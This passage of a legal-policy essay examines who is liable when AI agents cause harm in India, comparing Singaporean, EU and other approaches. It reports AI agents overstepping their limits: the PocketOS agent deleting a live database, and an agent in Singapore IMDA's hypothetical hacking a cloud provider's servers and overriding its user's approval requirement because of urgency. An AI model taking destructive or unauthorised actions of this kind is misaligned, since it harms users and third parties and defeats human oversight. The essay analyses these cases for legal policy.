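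The apology may even overstate what the agent did wrong. The rule it quoted prohibited destructive *git* commands, which change the stored history of source code. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command, so the agent didn't break that rule on a literal reading. A court would need the full instructions from both Cursor and PocketOS, which would be more informative than the apology.

| Question | Record needed | Why it matters |
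|---|---|---|
| Did a person approve the command? | Cursor's settings and approval log on 24 April | Approval, or a choice to run commands automatically, weakens the claim against Anysphere |
| What did the agent read and do before the deletion? | The full session log, with model version and tool calls | It shows whether the agent had any sign that the volume held live data |
| What did PocketOS see when it created the token? | Railway's token log and the screen as it then looked | A clear warning would shift blame to PocketOS |
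| Did staging and production share a volume? | The project's configuration before the deletion | A shared volume would be PocketOS's own mistake |
| When could Railway have restored the data? | Railway's support messages and backup logs | Railway may be responsible for most of the delay |

The timing of the recovery could affect the damages more than anything the agent did. If Railway needed only 30 minutes once the right people were involved, a prompt response on Friday afternoon would have restored the bookings before the rental firms opened on Saturday. Railway could therefore be liable for much of Saturday's disruption, even if a court held PocketOS entirely to blame for the deletion. For that, PocketOS would have to show that its early messages gave Railway enough information to act, and that Railway owed it a prompt recovery.

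Most of these records are on the suppliers' systems, and some can disappear. PocketOS should ask for them in writing at once and save dated copies of the documentation and terms, since a supplier can rewrite either before the case is heard. Crane wrote that PocketOS was documenting everything and had contacted lawyers. Chambers' account of Indian cyber security law also mentions preserving logs, internal breach documents and evidence of safeguards. A company that took care but hasn't kept these may be unable to prove it.

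### How far does DSCI's method get?

DSCI proposes looking at what each company controlled. This approach works well for identifying precautions. It also supports holding PocketOS responsible to the rental firms, because PocketOS chose the suppliers and ran the agent.

It is less helpful for deciding how to divide the blame. One judge might put 60 per cent on PocketOS for giving an agent access to its files without checking what was in them, while another might put 60 per cent on Railway because a single delay in its API would have protected every customer. Both would be judging by what each company controlled, and the press coverage of the guide gives no way to choose between them.

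DSCI's emphasis on hosting doesn't help much either, because it concerns where the model runs, and the main question here is who could delete the data. The idea of "decision spaces" doesn't settle that question, because PocketOS never gave the agent permission to delete a volume, Anysphere didn't choose the token, and Railway didn't know that an agent was using it. None of the three companies had decided that the agent should be able to delete the database. It could do so because of how their systems fitted together.

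## Does India need new liability law for AI agents?

The PocketOS case suggests that a claimant can usually find somebody to sue under existing law, but may struggle to prove the case or collect damages. India could leave these problems to its courts, amend some statutes or pass a separate AI law, though none of the main Indian proposals calls for the last of these. The government's advisers and the main advocates of reform both want to amend existing statutes, and they disagree mostly about which changes to make and how soon. The best-supported changes are fairly small. They would count software as a product and make companies keep an agent's records and hand them over when the agent harms someone.

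### Why did the government's advisers decide against an AI law?

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology appointed a committee in July 2025 to draft national AI guidelines. In the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, the committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given its assessment of the risks. It thought existing statutes could deal with many of them. For example, the Information Technology Act applies to people who impersonate others with deepfakes, and the data protection Act applies to companies that train models on personal data without consent. The committee wanted each industry's regulator to govern how that industry used AI, and preferred not to regulate the underlying technology. It also wanted AI to contribute to economic growth, and one of its seven principles is to put responsible innovation ahead of cautionary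 restraint, other things being equal.

Both examples involve somebody who misused AI or data. The law on such conduct is fairly clear, even if the culprit is hard to catch. Liability is harder to assign when an agent deletes a database while trying to finish a harmless task, because several companies may have contributed to the mistake and none intended it. The committee recognised that highly autonomous agents might force India to rethink its approach, so its conclusion was provisional.

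The committee also recommended amending the Information Technology Act to settle how it classifies AI systems, what obligations apply and how liability arises. The Act is more than 20 years old, and its definition of an intermediary is broad enough to include telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes. It is unclear how that definition applies to a system that produces its own content.

The committee favours graded liability, in which a company's responsibility depends on its function, the level of risk and the care it took. In the case of the overheating heater, an integrator that connected the agent to the safety settings without any check would bear more of the loss than the cloud company that stored the shop's files. This is a sensible way to divide a loss among companies, but the committee doesn't say whether the injured person could still recover the full loss from one of them.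 Grading by care could also weaken some claims. A heater's manufacturer can now be liable to a consumer for a defective design however careful it was, and the consumer would be worse off if a graded system replaced this rule.

In February 2026 the government's press office, PIB, acknowledged "insufficient clarity" about how liability applies to developers, deployers and end users. Under the action plan it published, the government would look for gaps and suggest amendments in the short term, amend laws in the medium term and adopt new ones in the long term. The plan gives no dates for these stages, so it is hard for a company signing a three-year contract to know which law will apply by the end of it.

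DSCI's guide takes the same general approach, applying existing doctrines to agents, as Rediff reported. The committee wanted official bodies such as the AI Safety Institute to publish guidance on how current law applies to AI, and DSCI's guide does part of that job. Unlike DSCI's guide, official guidance would show companies how the authorities read the law. It is unclear from press accounts of the guide whether DSCI supports the committee's amendments.

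### What would the reformers change?

The most detailed reform proposals come from Menon and colleagues at Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. They offer principles for legislators and leave the drafting for later, so an important question remains open in each proposal.

| Proposal | What it would change | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Liability based on control | Responsibility would follow each company's influence over the AI system, from development to use | Whether a claimant must still prove carelessness |
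| Wider definitions of "product" and "defect" | Product liability would cover software, models and datasets, including systems that change after sale | How unsafe a changing system must become before it is defective |
| Help with proof | Claimants would get evidence from companies, presumptions of causation and access to technical experts | What a claimant must show before a presumption applies |
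| Safe harbour for certified systems | Certified developers might have a defence against some claims | Who compensates people harmed by a certified system |
| Specialist AI benches | Judges with technical advisers would hear AI disputes | Who sits on the benches and how they are appointed |

The central idea is to base liability on control, so that when nobody can trace the cause of a failure, a court could ask which company was best placed to prevent it. In the heater case, that would point to the shop and the integrator, since either could have kept the agent away from the safety settings. But the neighbour can already make that argument in a negligence claim. A control rule would matter more in a claim against the model provider, whose part in a single failure is often impossible to prove.

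Menon and colleagues don't apply the idea consistently. They criticise SEBI for making brokers solely responsible for the output of their AI tools, and warn courts not to "conflate control with fault". Yet they suggest using control as a substitute for proof of causation. Their proposal doesn't settle whether a company should pay when an agent it controls causes harm despite every reasonable precaution.

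The guide also suggests that basing liability on control could distribute it more proportionately. A bill that does this should state that each company's share applies only between the companies, so that victims keep their right to full recovery under *Khenyei*.

The safe harbour comes from a California bill, SB 813, which would give developers a defence against certain civil claims if approved expert bodies had certified their systems. Menon and colleagues suggest that India study the idea. Certification could reward careful developers, but the safe harbour would leave the neighbour to pay for the damage to his flat unless another company or an insurer had to.

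Their plan for the courts is more cautious. India once had an intellectual property appeal board that combined judges with technical experts, but Parliament abolished it in 2021 after chronic vacancies and constitutional challenges. Menon and colleagues would therefore begin with AI benches inside existing High Courts or sector forums, and consider a separate court only after the law has developed, perhaps through a planned Digital India Act. High Court benches might improve decisions in large commercial disputes, but they would do little for a customer with a 30,000-rupee complaint, who would go to a consumer commission.

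#### Why companies haven't settled the question themselves

Amlan Mohanty's interviews for his CeRAI paper show that companies disagree sharply about who should be responsible for AI agents. Developers of the most advanced models argue that responsibility should lie with whoever is closest to where the agent acts. They say they see little of how customers use their models, and that contracts restrict them from looking. The companies that deploy agents respond that model developers design the safeguards and determine how customers can use the models. Both descriptions are accurate, so neither side is likely to persuade the other.

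Mohanty wants policymakers to resolve the question urgently, but he does not propose a liability rule. He recommends technical standards, independent checks, better records of what agents do, and voluntary commitments by AI laboratories and major deployers. One design, AI Chain, would record each step an agent takes and link each record cryptographically to the one before, so that an investigator could reconstruct the whole sequence.

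A record like that would have resolved several open questions about PocketOS. But a voluntary commitment gives PocketOS no right to see the record, and one researcher told Mohanty that such commitments rely on "trust me bro" rhetoric. His interviewees came from 11 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Reliance Jio. None represented an insurer or a consumer association, either of which might have pressed harder for a binding rule.

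### How did Singapore's lawyers treat a test case?

IMDA's working group tested negligence and strict liability on a hypothetical case. Alice uses an AI agent from Company Y as a personal assistant, and it can operate a computer much as she would. She lets it read a document that she stores with a cloud provider, Z, and that contains her phone number and credit card details. She also tells it to ask her before it buys anything, opens sensitive data she hasn't authorised or takes any other high-impact action.

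Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when registration opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance at that hour, as its terms allow, so the agent can't open the document. It hacks into Z's servers instead. The extra disruption costs Z money. The agent also accidentally makes other people's documents public, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves. According to the agent's written reasoning, hacking the servers was a high-impact action that normally required Alice's approval, but she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

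By October 2026, CERT-In was warning about AI models that had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during tests. This made the case seem less far-fetched than it may have when IMDA published it in May.

#### Under a negligence rule

Z and the other victims would first have to show that somebody owed them a duty of care. The group generally agreed that careless work by any of the companies could foreseeably harm the victims. It was less sure that the relationship between the companies and the victims was close enough, because a duty to everyone an agent might hack would be a duty to the world at large. The argument for a duty is that these companies intend people to use their products on a huge scale, and customers expect them to fix security flaws.

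The next question is what reasonable care required of each party. The group started from what each of them controlled.

| Party | What care might have required | Why a claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts; disclosing its remaining weaknesses | It couldn't anticipate every use of a general-purpose model |
| Tool provider | Blocking websites known to be harmful | The tool did what the agent selected |
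| Company Y | Testing whether the agent obeys users; building in approval steps | It had warned users that the agent might act unexpectedly |
| Alice | Giving the agent sensible limits; perhaps watching it | She set limits, and constant supervision would be a heavy burden |
| Z | Ordinary cyber security; perhaps measures to keep agents out | It had taken industry-standard precautions |

The group proposed judging Alice by the standard of a reasonable non-technical user, because Y sold the agent to the general public. That seems fair, since a company that sells everyone an agent that needs expert supervision bears more responsibility than a customer who believed the advertisement.

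Causation would also be hard to prove. The agent's written reasoning suggests that better instructions from Alice would have made no difference, since the agent had registered her instructions and gone ahead anyway. But such text does not always accurately describe how a model reached its decision. The victims would also have to show that their type of loss was foreseeable, and hacking is arguably an abnormal escalation for an assistant that books restaurants. Some members replied that everybody knows agents behave unexpectedly, but the group thought this too vague unless someone could define the type of harm. The incidents since May have made that easier, because unauthorised access to other companies' computers is now a known risk of advanced agents.

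The group accepted that the hack could have happened even if every party had taken reasonable care. In that case, Z and the other victims would recover nothing in negligence.

In India, Z might also claim compensation for unauthorised access under section 43 of the Information Technology Act. But a court would have to decide whether Y or Alice had gained access through the agent. If it chose Alice, a consumer would owe a cloud company damages for what her agent did while she was asleep, even though she had told it to ask first. An amendment to the Act could usefully rule that out.

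#### Under strict liability

The group then considered a regime in which victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. One version would let them claim against any of a defined set of companies, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer, which would then divide the loss partly according to how much each controlled. Another version would name one company to pay first, chosen for its finances or its closeness to the events, and let it recover money from the others.

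Suppose the identity theft victims lose 1 million rupees and the law names Y as the party that must compensate them in full. If Y can prove that the model developer was 60 per cent responsible, Y recovers 600,000 rupees from the developer, unless their contract sets a lower limit. The companies still have a complicated technical dispute, but the victims don't have to pay for it or wait for it to end. DSCI's objection to choosing a single liable party is compatible with such a rule.

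Members of the group disagreed about whether strict liability suits agents. The law has traditionally reserved it for dangerous activities and defective products, whose risks have clearer limits. An agent's mistakes can spread widely, so companies facing unlimited claims might stay out of some markets. Users might become careless if somebody else always paid. Strict liability would also treat a developer that tested its agent thoroughly like one that didn't, though this objection is much weaker if the companies divide the loss by fault afterwards, since the careful developer would then bear less of it. Some members answered that even a careful developer chose to release a product it knew to be unpredictable.

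The group discussed several compromises. A legislature could limit strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer cases, or cap the amount payable. It could also cut off liability after one or two "hops" from the agent's action. A one-hop limit would presumably cover Z, whose servers the agent attacked, but might exclude the people whose data was leaked and later used by thieves. Those people are the victims least able to protect themselves, so a cap seems fairer than a limit on hops.

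#### What the group left open

IMDA's paper makes no specific policy recommendations. It leaves three questions for further study: how to divide duties along the value chain, how to help people with little bargaining power, and who should bear a loss that nobody could have foreseen. To help people with little bargaining power, the group suggested faster and simpler forums for disputes, duties to keep records, presumptions that make claims easier to prove, and liability rules for particular sectors.

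Most members thought that judge-made law could handle many cases, though claimants would face serious practical difficulties. This somewhat supports DSCI's approach, because Indian and Singaporean negligence law both derive from English law. But the members included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta and nobody from a consumer association. Singapore also has an Unfair Contract Terms Act, which limits how far a company can disclaim liability. India has no general equivalent for contracts between businesses, so existing law would protect a small Indian shop less well than a similar shop in Singapore.

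### What will the EU's new rules change?

The European Union has gone further than either country with a revised Product Liability Directive that covers AI systems. According to IMDA, the directive applies only to systems that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it to an agent.

As Menon and colleagues describe it, the directive counts software and AI models as products, whether they come inside a device or as a cloud service. Liability without proof of fault extends beyond manufacturers to importers, distributors and companies that handle storage and delivery. A company that substantially modifies a product after its sale counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. In judging this, a court must consider whether the product keeps learning after its sale.

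Suppose the heater fire happened in an EU country and the neighbour sued the company that made the agent. He could ask the court to order the company to hand over the agent's log. His request would have to be specific and proportionate, and the court would protect trade secrets. The court could presume that the agent was defective if the company refused without a good reason, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once he had established a defect, the court could presume that it caused the fire if fires are a typical result of such a defect. The company could try to disprove each presumption.

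These rules would greatly help the neighbour, but they don't cover purely financial losses such as the stolen refund, the surplus packing boxes or the lost bookings. Copying the directive alone would improve India's law on fires and injuries but would not cover many of the failures that companies adopting agents are likely to see.

The EU also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have introduced presumptions and disclosure rules for fault-based claims, but later abandoned it. An Indian law that gave similar help to negligence claimants would therefore go further than the EU has.

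Product liability for AI agents depends heavily on how the law defines a product, and Australia and Japan define it differently. Australian consumer law expressly treats software as goods, though claimants still have to prove a defect and its connection to their harm. Japan's product liability law covers only tangible goods and judges a defect by the product's condition at delivery, so it is poorly suited to a model that changes later. India's Consumer Protection Act refers to gases, liquids and solids, which is close to Japan's wording and may not cover software. Parliament could fix this with a short amendment, so that consumers wouldn't have to spend years testing the point in court.

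### Where do the two sides disagree?

#### Proof of fault and causation

Supporters of existing law expect courts to adapt, and Indian courts have sometimes done so. In *Savita Garg v. National Heart Institute* (2004), the Supreme Court required a hospital to prove that it had taken proper care of a patient who died. The family didn't have to work out which member of staff had made the mistake. A court could treat an AI agent's operator in much the same way, because the operator, like the hospital, has the records and the expertise.

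Menon and colleagues worry that this would punish the most visible company rather than the most responsible one. They have a point about how the loss is finally divided. But having a visible company with a duty to explain itself makes it possible for the injured person to bring a claim, and that company can then claim against its suppliers.

Presumptions help victims when evidence is missing, but not when the evidence favours the defendant. A model provider that had skipped useful safety training could still rebut a presumption of causation by showing that most of the errors would have happened even with it. And if every company took reasonable care, changing the rules of evidence would not make any of them negligent. Only strict liability would then compensate the victim, so Parliament would have to decide whether victims should bear such losses themselves.

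Without reported consumer cases about AI, there is very little Indian evidence on how serious these difficulties are in practice. The committee's proposed national database of AI incidents could help, particularly if it recorded whether victims received compensation.

#### Access to evidence

The two sides are close to agreement on evidence and record-keeping. Menon and colleagues want companies to disclose evidence. Singapore's group suggested record-keeping requirements, and Mohanty wants every agent to produce a reliable record. The government's committee also supports audit trails, especially in critical sectors.

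Indian courts can already order a party to produce documents, and may assume that evidence it withholds would have damaged its case. That power is of little use if the records no longer exist. Menon and colleagues point out that the Consumer Protection Act doesn't require AI companies to keep detailed operating records. CERT-In's directions require companies to keep system logs for 180 days, while a consumer normally has two years to bring a claim. A company could therefore lawfully delete a log 18 months before the consumer's deadline.

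Requiring companies to keep records of an agent's actions, approvals and model versions for two years would close most of this gap. It would also help careful companies defend themselves. Apart from the cost of storage, the main drawback is the risk to privacy, because the logs would contain customers' messages. The rule would need to limit who could read the logs and require companies to delete them after two years.

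#### Suppliers abroad

No Indian statute can guarantee that a model provider in California or China will pay. The EU addresses this problem by making importers and some other companies within its market liable. India already has a similar rule for sellers of ordinary goods, and Parliament could extend it to companies that sell foreign AI agents in India. Menon and colleagues describe the EU's rule but don't recommend an Indian version.

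Such a rule would protect the customer at the expense of an Indian reseller, which might recover only a year's fees from its foreign supplier. But the reseller chose the supplier and can raise its prices or buy insurance. Mohanty sees cross-border disputes as a separate unresolved problem and recommends international coordination, while acknowledging that some major powers oppose it. None of these proposals includes figures on how often Indian claimants fail because a supplier is abroad, so the size of the problem is unknown.

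#### Bankrupt defendants

Making a different company liable doesn't help the neighbour if that company has no money. *Khenyei* helps him when another careless company is solvent. If the only careless company is a bankrupt integrator, he gets nothing, even under strict liability.

India deals with this problem in road accidents by requiring vehicle owners to carry insurance for harm to other people. The Motor Vehicles Act also lets some victims claim without proving fault. A similar scheme could cover agents that control heaters, vehicles or medical equipment, but it would be difficult to introduce now, while insurers are still working out how to price AI risks. Singapore's group left insurance for later study. Neither Mohanty nor Menon and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance, which is surprising if their aim is to get victims paid.

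#### The cost to small developers

Opponents of stricter liability fear that it would drive small companies out of the market. The best evidence comes from medical implants. Menon and colleagues cite research by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that implant innovation fell sharply after American suppliers of the materials faced a greater risk of lawsuits. The suppliers faced the legal risk, but innovation suffered among their customers, which makes the finding a warning about value chains in particular. A model provider that feared unlimited claims might likewise refuse to serve startups that build medical or industrial agents.

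The finding doesn't show that every reform would have this effect. A duty to keep logs costs a startup far less than unlimited strict liability. Certification falls in between, and it could favour large companies even though it is meant to encourage innovation. If a certificate cost 500,000 rupees, it would take a fifth of the annual revenue of a startup that earned 2.5 million rupees a year, but a negligible share of a large technology company's revenue.

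Existing law has costs for small developers too. A startup that can't predict what a court will decide may have to pay for legal advice before every contract, and its customers may demand an unlimited indemnity because they are equally unsure. A statute that imposed strict liability but set a moderate cap for small companies could reduce the startup's risk.
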